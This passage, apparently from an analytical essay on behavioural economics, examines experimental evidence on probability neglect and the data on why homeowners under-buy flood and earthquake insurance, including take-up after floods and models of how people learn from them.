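The answers about cash were roughly sensible. People offered more than the expected loss at 1% (20 cents) and slightly less than it at 99% ($19.80), as prospect theory predicts. The answers about the shock hardly changed, even though the shock became 99 times as likely. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, and people offered 70 times that.

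Presumably nobody would pay to avoid a shock that had no chance of happening, so raising the chance from 0% to 1% adds $7 to what people would pay, while raising it from 1% to 99% adds only $3. Rottenstreich and Hsee predicted this pattern because they thought people respond to how the possible outcome makes them feel. The weighting curve should therefore be steeper near zero and flatter in the middle for an emotional outcome than for money. Physiological experiments that Sunstein cites are consistent with this. People waiting for a possible shock reacted more when they expected a stronger one, but the stated probability had no effect.

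In 2010, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov proposed a less interesting explanation for the flat answers. Someone who faces a 1% chance of losing $20 can multiply the two numbers, but a shock has no dollar amount to multiply. In one of their experiments, people who first priced a consumer item were as sensitive to probability when valuing a gamble for it as when valuing a gamble for money. Consumer items don't arouse much emotion, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of shocks.

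### A cancer risk in plain and vivid words

Sunstein ran his own test on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. They gave the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. Each student saw one of four versions. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the question either simply mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". The average offers, with medians in brackets, were:

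| Cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Making the risk ten times larger raised the average offer by 173% under the plain description and by 81% under the vivid one. Sunstein called this highly suggestive, but noted that the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 and $108. So whether the vivid description made people less sensitive to probability depends on whether one compares percentages or dollars. The vivid description also raised the average offer across both risks from $129.61 to $188.33, but that difference wasn't significant either.

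The students clearly responded weakly to probability under both descriptions. With the two descriptions combined, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the average offer, from $103.57 to $220.73. At those prices, a million people would pay about $104 million to prevent one expected cancer death at the lower risk, and about $22 million per expected death at the higher risk.

The design probably contributed to this. Students chose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more. If removing the smaller risk is worth $100 to someone, removing the larger one should be worth about $1,000, an amount the options didn't let them state. Every student was also paying to bring the risk down to zero, and people pay more to eliminate a risk than for an equal reduction that leaves some risk. A student who wanted to feel safe might not care much how small the initial risk was, regardless of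 how the question described the cancer.

### How well the flattening has held up

In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 7 of 20 people (35%) chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize, 14 of 20 (70%) did. If one fewer person in the 1% group had chosen the kiss, the difference would not have reached the usual level of statistical significance.

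*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people, as part of a project that tested 28 published findings on samples from 36 countries and territories. This time, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the experiments in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The failed replication weakens the theory behind both experiments, but it doesn't show that the shock result was wrong, because choosing a pleasant prize is different from paying to avoid pain.

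Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, found better evidence for flattening and also tested the objection that a shock has no number attached. First, 82 students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then made 44 choices between two drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also made 44 matching choices about money, in which each side effect was replaced by losing the amount the student would have paid to avoid it. A student who chose consistently would pick the matching option both times. On average, students did so in only 54.7% of cases, little more than the 50% expected from random choices.

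Prospect theory best described 95% of the students in the choices about money, but only 29% in the choices about drugs. Another 31% were better described by the minimax rule, which is to choose the drug with the milder side effect and ignore the probabilities. Neither model did better than guessing for the remaining 40%. These figures are for the half of the students who saw the side effects alone. The other half also saw the price they had put on each side effect, and their results were similar, so the lack of prices doesn't seem to explain the weaker sensitivity to probability in the drug choices. Suter and colleagues also found less sensitivity to probability for the more upsetting outcomes within each category, including the larger losses of money.

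Emotion may lead some people to ignore probability altogether, but they were a minority even here. The students who fitted neither model weaken the broader conclusion, because people who answer haphazardly also look insensitive to probability.

Those side effects were all imaginary, and experiments with real unpleasant outcomes have had conflicting results. In *Money does not stink*, participants gambled with unpleasant odours that they might really have to smell, and with the amounts of money they would pay to avoid those odours. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with odours than with money. But in *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between gambles with real electric shocks, and the fitted probability weighting curve was similar to the curves from earlier experiments about losing money.

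That second experiment comes closest to directly testing Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock result, and it doesn't support it. The type of question might explain the difference, since Rottenstreich and Hsee asked for a price. Ozdemir and Morone's students also paid more attention to the size of a loss when naming a price than when deciding yes or no. But Suter and colleagues' students made choices too and still showed flattening, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

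A related finding about emotion has held up better. In 2000, Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned a technology was riskier judged it less beneficial, and that people who learned it was more beneficial judged it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two larger studies that again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. These findings support the idea that people judge a technology partly by their general feeling about it, but the studies didn't test whether that feeling makes people ignore probability.

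### Naming the cause of a loss

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for insurance policies that differed only in the causes of loss they covered. People would pay an average of $14.12 for $100,000 of life insurance against terrorism on a flight to London, but only $12.13 for the same cover against death from any cause. They would pay $89.10 for hospital insurance that covered disease and $69.55 for insurance that covered accidents, but only $41.53 for insurance that covered a hospital stay for any reason.

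The broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does, so it can't be worth less. Sunstein's explanation is that the word "terrorism" brings a disaster to mind and crowds out thoughts of how unlikely it is. Johnson's explanation is availability, meaning that people judge an attack likelier because they can easily think of terrorist attacks. If Johnson is right, people are still using probabilities, but wrong ones, so giving them the correct figure might help, whereas it will make little difference if Sunstein is right. Sunstein accepted that the two explanations are hard to separate in practice.

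Dread doesn't seem necessary, because the gap between the narrow and broad policies was much larger for hospital cover than for flights, though "disease" and "accident" are hardly more frightening than "terrorism". Naming any specific cause may be enough to help people think of ways they could need the policy. The gap also goes against the prediction that a person with a threshold will prefer one policy covering several hazards. A buyer who reads "any reason" may not think of the separate hazards, and so may not add up their probabilities.

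Johnson and colleagues argued that real insurance markets show the same kinds of effect. Johnson's 2004 example is car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where sales differed by a billion dollars depending on whether drivers saw an extra charge for the right to sue or a discount for giving it up. This is good evidence that wording matters when people spend real money, but it involves no vivid cause or rare disaster.

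### From ignoring a risk to dreading it

These results suggest how the same person could neglect one rare disaster and overreact to another. If a risk is dull, she may treat it as zero. If she can picture it and dreads it, she may pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of it as she would if it were almost certain. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* limits its claim about excessive action to risks that are already in people's minds. Something as small as a news photograph or a different word could then switch the response on or off by changing how a risk feels, even though the risk itself stayed the same.

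Sunstein describes experiments in which Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, and from radon, a radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. At the same level of risk, people who read about nuclear waste felt more threatened and were readier to act. The outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced this effect, but it still matched a 2,000-fold difference.

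Another possible explanation, besides probability neglect, is that people object more to a danger that a company creates than to a natural one that is equally likely to kill them. Sunstein accepted that people care about whether a risk is voluntary or fairly distributed, but thought such values explain only part of the gap between the public and experts. In the nuclear waste case, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. The difficulty of judging small numbers explains that result, but concern about fairness doesn't.

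Other evidence looks less like a switch from ignoring a risk to paying heavily to prevent it. Sunstein's gruesome wording raised the average offer by only 45%, and his averages don't show how many students offered nothing under each description. In a study of risky investments that he cites, the probability of a loss changed what people would pay but hardly changed how worried they felt. So people can consider the odds when they spend money even if their worry doesn't reflect them. None of these experiments showed that changing only how a rare disaster felt could make people who had ignored it pay heavily to prevent it.

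Sunstein still concluded that a government trying to raise concern about a genuine danger should describe the worst case instead of quoting probabilities.

Most of these answers came from people who would never have to pay what they offered, and many participants were students. Using hypothetical payments may not much affect whether someone would pay anything at all, since Robinson and Botzen found no detectable difference in thresholds when they put money at stake. It matters more for the amounts. A student who offers $100 to remove a cancer risk doesn't have to give up anything else, or pay again next year to remove another one. Her answer can't show whether her fear would last long enough for her to buy a water filter or an insurance policy.

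Sunstein expected experience and markets to weaken probability neglect. He cites a study in which frequent flyers would accept less cost and delay than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster. He thought neglect would do the most harm in politics, where frightened people can demand regulation without seeing what it costs them. Asking students what they would each pay for their own safety doesn't test this claim about politics.

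## Who buys flood and earthquake insurance

Sales records show what homeowners do when they have to think of insurance themselves and pay for it every year, although not why.

### The survey behind the puzzle

The American government began offering flood insurance in 1969. Ordinary homeowners' policies don't cover floods, and the government kept premiums on existing homes well below cost, so standard theory predicted strong demand. But fewer than 3,000 of the country's 21,000 flood-prone communities joined in the first four years, and fewer than 275,000 homeowners chose to buy a policy. Rapid City, South Dakota, joined in April 1971. When a flood did $163 million of damage there in June 1972, only 29 policies were in force.

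In *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues set out to explain this. In 1974, they interviewed 2,055 homeowners in 43 flood-prone areas across 13 states, and 1,006 homeowners in 18 earthquake-prone areas of California. Half of them had insurance against the hazard, so the survey can compare buyers with non-buyers but can't show how common buying was. Congress had only just started to make some owners on flood plains buy insurance, so most of the buyers had chosen to.

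Kunreuther and colleagues compared expected utility theory with a sequential model of choice. In the second, an owner doesn't consider insurance until something makes her concerned about the hazard, such as a recent flood or a conversation with a neighbour. If she thinks a flood is extremely unlikely, she may not be interested in the details of a policy even when someone hands them to her.

Most of the homeowners knew that the insurance existed, but they knew much less about government relief or other ways to limit their losses, and few had taken precautions. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people have a threshold of concern, which may vary between people and situations. They based this mainly on the urn and farm games, not on the interviews. They noted that an uninsured owner who is interviewed may call a flood very unlikely in order to justify having no insurance. Low estimates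 among the uninsured therefore fit a threshold but do not establish one.

Eight months after the San Fernando earthquake of February 1971, the Insurance Company of North America advertised earthquake insurance in California's main newspapers and on television, and gave its agents brochures to mail to customers. The company sold 61 policies the next month and about 17 a month over the seven months after that.

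People who went without earthquake insurance after someone spelled out the risk weren't necessarily ignoring it, because the policy wasn't obviously a good deal. Insuring a wooden house for $30,000 cost about $60 a year, and the owner had to pay the first $1,500 of any damage, or 5% of the sum insured. Among the Californians in the 1974 survey, 15% had suffered structural damage from an earthquake, and the damage averaged only $1,200, because wooden houses absorb shaking well. An owner who went by this experience could reasonably expect the policy to pay out almost never. The policy was valuable in the rare case where the house collapsed, but she could learn little about that from past damage.

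In *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the study, announced that the study's findings still held. According to the announcement, most people were reluctant to insure because they believed a disaster wouldn't happen to them, and Kunreuther thought that neither cost nor perceived likelihood mattered much in most people's decisions. Kunreuther's view is hard to reconcile with the threshold rule, which makes perceived likelihood decisive.

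### How many people have cover now

Take-up is still low. The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* gives the share of the state's home insurance policies that also had earthquake cover in 2025:

| Type of policy | Share with earthquake cover | Average earthquake premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homeowners | 15.24% | $1,440 |
| Condominium | 14.13% | $538 |
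| Renters | 13.30% | $87 |
| Mobile home | 18.95% | $340 |
| Dwelling fire (a more basic policy) | 2.91% | $953 |
| All residential | 12.48% | $956 |

Renters paid about a sixteenth of what homeowners paid, and a slightly smaller share of them had cover. The comparison isn't a clean test of whether price matters, because the average renter insured about $30,000 of property, compared with about $890,000 for a homeowner, and paid more per dollar of cover. But few renters can have gone without cover because they couldn't afford the $87 premium.

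Less than 4% of American households have a federal flood policy, according to *Floods Can Happen Anywhere*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the federal insurance programme. In Italy, about 6% of homes have insurance against natural disasters.

The number of federal flood policies has also fallen, from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, according to *Flood Insurance*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that growth in private flood insurance, which made up 14% of all policies by 2025, offset the decline.

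A national share of 4% is not in itself evidence of neglect, because most homes are unlikely to flood. Comparing coverage with risk is more informative. *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026) reports that federal policies cover 2.4% of properties, while 8.4% are at severe or extreme risk of flooding. In the part of eastern Kentucky where floods killed more than 40 people in 2022, about 47% of properties were at that level of risk and 2.1% were insured, about the same share as today.

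### Owners for whom flood insurance is a bargain

These counts don't show whether the uninsured owners would have been better off with insurance. Four Federal Reserve economists tried to find out in *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*). They combined federal flood insurance records with estimates of flood damage for 92.3 million single-family homes. The estimates came from First Street, a research group that simulates flooding from rivers, rain, tides and storm surges and estimates the cost of repairing the damage.

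For each home, they calculated the expected loss that insurance would not cover:

G = E[max(0, D − C)]

where D is the damage from a flood, C is the amount of cover and E is the average over all possible floods, weighted by probability. Subtracting the cover from the expected loss would give the wrong answer. Take a house with $250,000 of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a flood that does $400,000 of damage. Its expected loss is $4,000 a year, far less than its cover, but the owner would still have to find $150,000 after a flood, so G is $1,500 a year.

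The public records of insurance policies don't include addresses, so Amornsiripanitch and colleagues assumed that the homes with the largest expected losses in each neighbourhood had the most cover. This assumption makes their estimate of uninsured losses low.

Nearly 6 million homes had some expected flood loss, totalling $24.4 billion a year. Of this, insurance would not cover $17.1 billion, or 70%. The gap was wider outside the special flood hazard areas, the land that FEMA maps as having at least a 1% chance of flooding each year:

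| Homes with some expected flood loss | Inside mapped areas | Outside mapped areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of homes | 1.7 million | 4.2 million |
| Share with federal flood insurance | 59.5% | 22% |
| Share of expected losses without cover | 52% | 84% |
| Expected losses without cover, per year | $5.3 billion | $11.9 billion |

GAO estimates take-up at 43% inside the mapped areas and 2% outside them. Its figures are lower than the economists' partly because it counts all properties, including those with no modelled flood loss, while the economists count only at-risk homes and match policies to the riskiest of them.

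According to standard theory, homeowners should buy full cover if the yearly premium is no higher than the expected loss. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found about 2.18 million homes that met this condition, estimating premiums for uninsured homes from what insured neighbours paid per dollar of cover. Of these homes, 88% had less than full cover. These owners' uninsured expected losses averaged $7,208 a year, though the median was $1,661.

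The 88% overstates how many owners ignore floods, because nearly a quarter of the underinsured homes already had $250,000 of cover, the most that the federal programme sells. A better measure of possible neglect is the share with no federal policy at all, which was 60% overall, 31% inside the mapped areas and 75% outside them. The result doesn't seem to depend mainly on the price estimates, because at least 70% of the underinsured would still have gained from buying at the highest premiums in their area.

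The damage estimates are a bigger worry. They can change a lot between versions of the First Street data: an earlier version gave an expected loss for single-family homes of $17.5 billion a year instead of $24.4 billion. Homes are also counted as bargains when their modelled loss is high relative to their premium, so homes whose risk the model overstates are more likely to be in that group. Some owners who look negligent may know from living there that their risk is lower than the model's estimate.

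Even if the estimates are right, a threshold doesn't obviously explain the largest gaps. A fifth of the homes account for 80% of the total, and each is short by more than $10,000 a year. Unless the house is very expensive, an expected loss that large means frequent flooding. If each flood did $250,000 of damage, floods would have to come more than once every 25 years on average. An owner who judged those odds correctly and ignored them because of a threshold would need a p* above 4%. It seems more likely that she doesn't know how high the risk is.

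The share of homes with too little cover also rises with the severity of the flood. Outside the mapped areas, it is 37% for a flood that comes once in 20 years and 93% for one that comes once in 500. Owners buy one policy for floods of every size, so this rise doesn't show that they neglect the rarest ones. Much of it must come from bigger floods reaching homes that smaller ones miss, and doing more damage than the policy limit.

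Amornsiripanitch and colleagues suggested that wrong beliefs about risk were part of the explanation, and tested this using attitudes to climate change. Where the share of people who expected global warming to harm them personally was 10% higher, uninsured losses were 28.5% lower. The difference fell to 18.1% when they also included the shares of registered Republicans and graduates. They controlled for expected flood damage, income and house values, among other things, and left out homes that already had the maximum cover.

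Insurance and climate experts disputed this explanation. Rahim (2025), in *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say*, quotes one who said there were "a bazillion other reasons" for not buying flood insurance. Their objection is a good one because the data compare places, not individuals. A county where many people worry about warming may also have stricter lenders or residents with longer memories of floods. A flood could also make residents both worry about the climate and buy insurance. Even if beliefs do cause the gap, they suggest that some owners underestimate the risk, which they could do without having a threshold.

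### What New York homeowners believed

To tell whether owners misjudge their risk or ignore risks below some threshold, researchers need to know how large owners think their risk is. In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) surveyed by phone 1,035 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City. They had planned the survey for late 2012, but Hurricane Sandy flooded the city that October, so they waited six months. About 70% of the people they reached had suffered flood damage from Sandy.

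The interviewers told homeowners that some people consider the chance of a flood too low to be concerned about, and so below their threshold level of concern, and asked whether this applied to them. Twenty-eight percent said yes, 68% said no and 4% didn't know.

That is a high number of unconcerned people for a sample in which most had recently been flooded. But it was close to a leading question, and a person can be unconcerned about a flood without treating its probability as zero. The answers also don't match people's estimates of the risk as a common threshold would predict. If everyone had a p* of 1%, those who said yes would put the chance of a flood below 1% and those who said no would put it above. After allowing for other differences, those who said yes gave probabilities only about a quarter lower than those who said no, in a sample whose estimates ranged from nearly zero to about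 70%. So either thresholds vary enormously between people, or the question measured something else, such as a general tendency not to worry.

The interviewers told homeowners that experts expected a flood in New York's high-risk zones about once in 100 years, then asked whether they expected floods at their own homes more or less often than that. They narrowed the range with a second question and then asked for a best estimate. Of the homeowners, 46% expected floods more often than once in 100 years, and 17% less often. Their answers barely varied with the official map. In the zone that FEMA rates as safest, 49% expected floods more often than once in 100 years, compared with 46% in the most dangerous zone.

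Botzen and colleagues compared the best estimates with a model based on 549 simulated storms, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 50% of the model's figure:

| | Too low | About right | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage from a flood | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Expected loss (probability × damage) | 35% | 18% | 48% |

This test is slightly lopsided, because an answer half the model's figure counts as correct and an answer twice the figure counts as too high. But when Botzen and colleagues narrowed the margin to 25%, 58% of people still overestimated the probability and 28% underestimated it. The finding about damage is less robust. With a margin of 75%, people were almost as likely to overestimate the damage as to underestimate it, so most of the underestimates weren't extremely far off. Homeowners who had experienced flood damage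 seem to have based their estimates on what their last flood cost.

Botzen and colleagues saw the overestimated probabilities as consistent with prospect theory. But someone who thinks a 1% flood has a 5% chance is wrong about the probability itself, which is different from giving a probability too much weight in a decision.

Going by their own estimates, about half of these homeowners would have found insurance a better deal than it was, and about a third a worse one. So underestimating the risk can't explain why most people go without insurance, at least in a city that has recently flooded. Before Sandy, only 20% of households in the area the storm flooded had flood insurance, but nobody had recorded what they believed at the time. The study covered only beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the 28% who called the risk too low to worry about were the ones without insurance.

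### Why low take-up can't reveal a threshold

Suppose that 1,000 owners each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000, and that 250 of them buy insurance at the actuarially fair price of $2,000. The other 750 may all ignore risks as small as 1%. Or they may think the chance is only 0.1%. A household with that belief, $500,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility would pay at most about $255 for the cover, so it would refuse to pay $2,000 even if it took the risk into account. Other owners may have no spare cash, expect the government to pay, or have so little equity that the lender would take most of the loss. All of these explanations would produce the same purchase records.

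These explanations differ in what they predict would persuade the owners to buy insurance. Cutting the premium to $250 would persuade owners who think the chance is 0.1%, but not those who ignore the risk. Telling owners the correct probability would also persuade the first group, but not owners who ignore even a 1% chance. Existing evidence can at least show which explanations are insufficient on their own.

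### Price

Price matters to many people. The federal flood insurance programme has been moving towards premiums that reflect each home's risk, and about 66% of premiums rose in the first year of the new system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. A December 2025 study found that the increases substantially reduced take-up, with steep falls in poorer communities, according to Insurance Business's *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*. In a 1989 survey of 3,500 Californian homeowners, only 5 to 9% had taken any measures to reduce earthquake losses to their houses. The Cato Institute reports that the others' main reason was that the measures cost too much for the benefit they expected.

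Policyholders who drop their cover when its price rises don't refute the threshold rule, because they had presumably been taking the risk seriously. The rule predicts that people without insurance won't respond to a low price. Heavily subsidized cover attracted few buyers in the 1970s, which supports this prediction. But inertia, which Royal found in an experiment with 156 students, would also make people without insurance slow to respond to a low price.

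Some owners cannot afford insurance, which is different from thinking it overpriced. In the poorest 30% of neighbourhoods that Amornsiripanitch and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the owners who would gain from full cover lacked it. Their uninsured expected losses averaged over 18% of local household income, compared with under 5% in the richest 30% of neighbourhoods. Richer areas also had large gaps in cover, so poverty explains only part of the shortfall.

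### Mistrust and expected aid

Kunreuther and Pauly suspected that many people avoid disaster insurance because they expect to be overcharged. If that were the main reason, federal flood insurance should have sold well, because the government set the price and kept it low. In California, some home insurers offer earthquake cover through the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed body, while others arrange it elsewhere. In 2025, 11.1% of policies from insurers using the authority had earthquake cover, compared with 15.5% of policies from the others, although the authority charged less per dollar insured. This is weak evidence because the customers and policies differ in other ways, but it doesn't suggest that private insurers put people off. People may still doubt that any insurer, public or private, will pay a claim in full.

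Kunreuther and colleagues found that most homeowners knew little about relief programmes, so these homeowners can't have skipped insurance because they were counting on government aid. Counting on it would have been reasonable in the early 1970s. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that lends to disaster victims, approved $1.2 billion in loans, and victims never had to repay over $540 million of it.

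Federal aid is now much smaller relative to the losses. Federal grants to repair property averaged $349 million a year from 2014 to 2023, less than 1.5% of the expected flood damage to single-family homes. Disaster loans are larger but have to be repaid, so insurance is cheaper when the premium is below the expected loss. People who rely on federal aid instead are probably misinformed. GAO lists overestimating aid among the reasons people don't buy flood insurance, along with the mistaken belief that ordinary home insurance covers floods. These mistakes lower take-up even if people have no threshold below which they ignore a risk, because owners expect someone else to bear the loss.

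### Mortgages and the duty to buy

For some owners, going without insurance is a sensible financial choice. Suppose an owner has $20,000 of her own money in a house and owes the bank the rest. If a flood does $200,000 of damage, she can stop paying the mortgage and leave. Where the bank can't pursue her for the debt, she loses $20,000, her credit record and the cost of moving. If such a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, her average loss is a little over $200 a year, and a $2,000 policy would mostly protect the bank. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues had no data on household wealth and counted people like her as underinsured, so their total probably includes some who were acting rationally.

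This can't explain the choices of owners who have paid off their mortgages or built up a large stake in their homes. In the 1974 survey, the average homeowner had lived in the neighbourhood for 10 to 14 years, depending on the type of area, so many probably had a large stake.

Because lenders are exposed to flood losses, federal law requires anyone with a federally backed mortgage in a special flood hazard area to have flood insurance. Congress introduced the requirement in 1973, after the voluntary programme had failed to attract buyers. By July 1977, there were more than a million residential policies. GAO calls the rule the main reason people buy flood insurance.

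The rule makes take-up a poor guide to what people think about floods. An owner inside a mapped area may have a policy only because her bank requires it, and an uninsured owner there may have no mortgage and so not be subject to the rule. Enforcement is also patchy. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021) reports that the violation regulators found most often was a property under the rule with too little flood insurance or none.

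Take-up outside the mapped areas is better evidence of what people want, because most owners there are free to choose. Only 25% of the owners there who could buy insurance for no more than their expected loss had a federal policy. But the official map shows no special danger where they live, and many may take that as a sign that they are safe. We therefore can't tell from low take-up alone whether owners are ignoring small risks or trusting the map.

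Citizens, Florida's state-backed home insurer, has been phasing in a requirement that its customers carry flood insurance. The state has also been moving those customers to private companies, which has freed many of them from the requirement. Claims Journal's *Without Citizens Policies, Floridians Likely Dropped Flood Coverage at the Worst Time* (2026) reports that many of them have probably dropped their flood cover since the move, although changing insurer did not change their risk of flooding.

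## What happens to insurance demand after a disaster

Counts of insured and uninsured homes in the same towns before and after a flood can help explain why people go without insurance, because the flood changes what residents know or feel about flooding but not their flood maps or mortgage rules. A count from a single year can't show why people go uninsured.

American floods come close to a natural experiment because, given a town's geography, the year in which it floods is largely a matter of chance. Federal premiums also didn't depend on whether a house had flooded. The government set base rates nationwide for about ten types of flood zone, and from 1996 to 2005 it raised them by only 0.6% to 1.5% a year after inflation. Price changes therefore don't explain any rise in a town's insurance purchases after a flood.

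### A jump and a slow fade

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted federal flood policies per resident in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. He treated a community as flooded if the president had declared a flood disaster in its county and the government had paid at least one claim for public damage there. He compared take-up in each year with take-up in the year before the flood, controlling for other changes in the same state.

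Gallagher found no trend in flood insurance take-up before a flood. Take-up was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, and then it fell steadily. After nine years, it was no longer distinguishable from its level before the flood. When a community flooded again, the pattern repeated.

The 9% rise is relative to existing take-up, so it was small in absolute terms. In a town where 100 of every 1,000 homes had insurance, 109 would have it a year after the flood and 891 still wouldn't. Many of those 891 homes would have stayed dry, since damage to one public building was enough for a community to count as flooded. Even so, most uninsured people didn't buy a policy after a flood in their own town.

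Insurance take-up rose by about the same amount whether a flood's cost per resident was above or below the median. Gallagher concluded that people learned from a flood how likely floods were, but not how much damage they did. That fits the threshold rule, under which people first ask whether a hazard is likely enough to bother with. But the median flood cost only $20 per resident of the affected counties, and a per-resident average is a poor measure of the damage any one homeowner saw.

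### Floods on the local news

Gallagher also used a longer panel, beginning in 1980, to study communities that were not flooded. Take-up rose by about 3% in those that shared a television market with a flooded community, a third of the rise in flooded communities. Local stations ran three times as many flood stories when their market had a declared flood disaster, and the response was larger when more of the market was flooded.

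In large television markets, such as Minneapolis's, which stretches more than 400 miles, viewers far from a flood reacted as strongly as viewers close to it. Communities near a flood but in a different television market mostly didn't react, except those in the county next door.

People also did not react more when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own, although that flood was the most informative about their own risk. So the response seems to depend more on seeing a flood than on what it implies about their risk, as the availability explanation predicts. But viewers may not know which counties resemble theirs.

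### How much one more flood should matter

A jump in demand after a flood isn't irrational in itself, since a flood is evidence that floods happen. Gallagher tested whether the size and speed of the response matched what a careful learner would do. His learner starts with a rough belief about the yearly chance of a flood and updates it with each year's outcome. After t years with S floods, her estimate is

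E[p] = (S + α) / (t + α + β)

where α and β describe the belief she started with. If α is 1 and β is 9, she starts at 10%, and holds that belief about as firmly as if she had already watched ten years with one flood.

Suppose two towns have each had 5 floods in 50 years, and residents of both put the yearly chance at 6/60, or 10%. In year 51, one town floods and the other doesn't. The estimate rises to 7/61, or 11.5%, in the flooded town and falls to 6/61, or 9.8%, in the dry one. This gap of 1.6 percentage points closes slowly because the flood stays on the record. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates are 7/70 and 6/70, and the gap is still 1.4 points.

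Gallagher's alternative learner gives old years less weight. She multiplies each year's outcome by δ for every year that has passed since. If δ is 0.8, last year's flood counts for 0.8 of a flood and one from ten years ago for about 0.1. Her whole record is worth only about five years of evidence, so a new flood moves her a long way and then wears off. Suppose that her weighted record also shows one flood every ten years. The gap between the two towns is then:

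| Time since the flood | Learner who uses the full record | Learner who discounts old years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same year | 1.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 5 years | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 9 years | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

The insurance data look like the right-hand column. Gallagher simulated beliefs from county flood records going back to 1958. When the simulated learner used the full record, its beliefs generally rose too little after a flood and fell too slowly afterwards to match the insurance data. Among the versions that fitted the data acceptably, the best one always discounted older floods.

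This doesn't show that anyone forgot. In an average year, 5.5% of a county's residents were new arrivals, who may not have known about earlier floods. When Gallagher assumed that people considered only the years they had lived in the county, many versions of the model fitted without any discounting. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations than in shrinking ones, but counties with more newcomers didn't respond differently from counties with fewer. At 5.5% a year, about 60% of residents would still be there nine years after a flood, so turnover alone would leave much of the rise in place.

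Availability would also produce a jump and a fade, even if people never estimated a probability. Gallagher couldn't separate the three explanations because his data showed how many policies each community had but not who held them. The count fell by one whether an owner dropped her policy or sold her house to an uninsured newcomer.

### Cover that disaster aid requires

Part of the rise in flood insurance purchases after a flood comes from the rules of federal disaster grants. People who receive these grants in a high-risk flood area have to buy flood insurance and keep it, usually for three years.

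Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, found that a hurricane in the Atlantic and Gulf states from 2001 to 2010 raised flood insurance purchases by 7.2% the following year. The effect was gone within three years. After accounting for policies that disaster aid required, she found that hurricanes raised voluntary purchases by only 1.5%.

If that is right, most of the jump and fade in take-up isn't evidence about memory. But the requirement that grant recipients buy insurance can't explain why people also bought it in towns that only saw a flood on television, since those people had no grants. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, studied only places where insurance is voluntary and found that take-up still rose 7% in the year after a disaster declaration. The effect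 was gone after five years, and sooner in inland states. So the voluntary response is probably real and short-lived, though the two studies give different estimates of its size.

Choi and colleagues also found that a flood raised insurance take-up substantially more if there had been another flood the year before. This is hard to explain with either of Gallagher's learning models, since both just add each flood to a running count. People may dismiss a first flood as a fluke and take a second one seriously.

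### Where the rise lasts

Averages over thousands of towns could combine people who learn something lasting from a flood with people who learn nothing. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, separated two such groups in New York after Hurricane Sandy. They tracked insurance in 729 census tracts from 2009 to 2021. A version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance* in 2025 as *Learning from experience*. Sandy flooded 87% of the houses inside the special flood hazard area and 32% of those up to 250 metres outside it.

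Inside the zone, the number of policies rose by about 45% in the year after the storm, and the increase had vanished by the fourth year. Between 50% and 70% of the extra policies were of a cheap type for aid recipients, who had to hold it for three years. When that cover ended, owners had to pay much more for a regular policy, and most dropped their insurance. The decline could therefore be a response to the higher price as easily as to fading memories of the flood.

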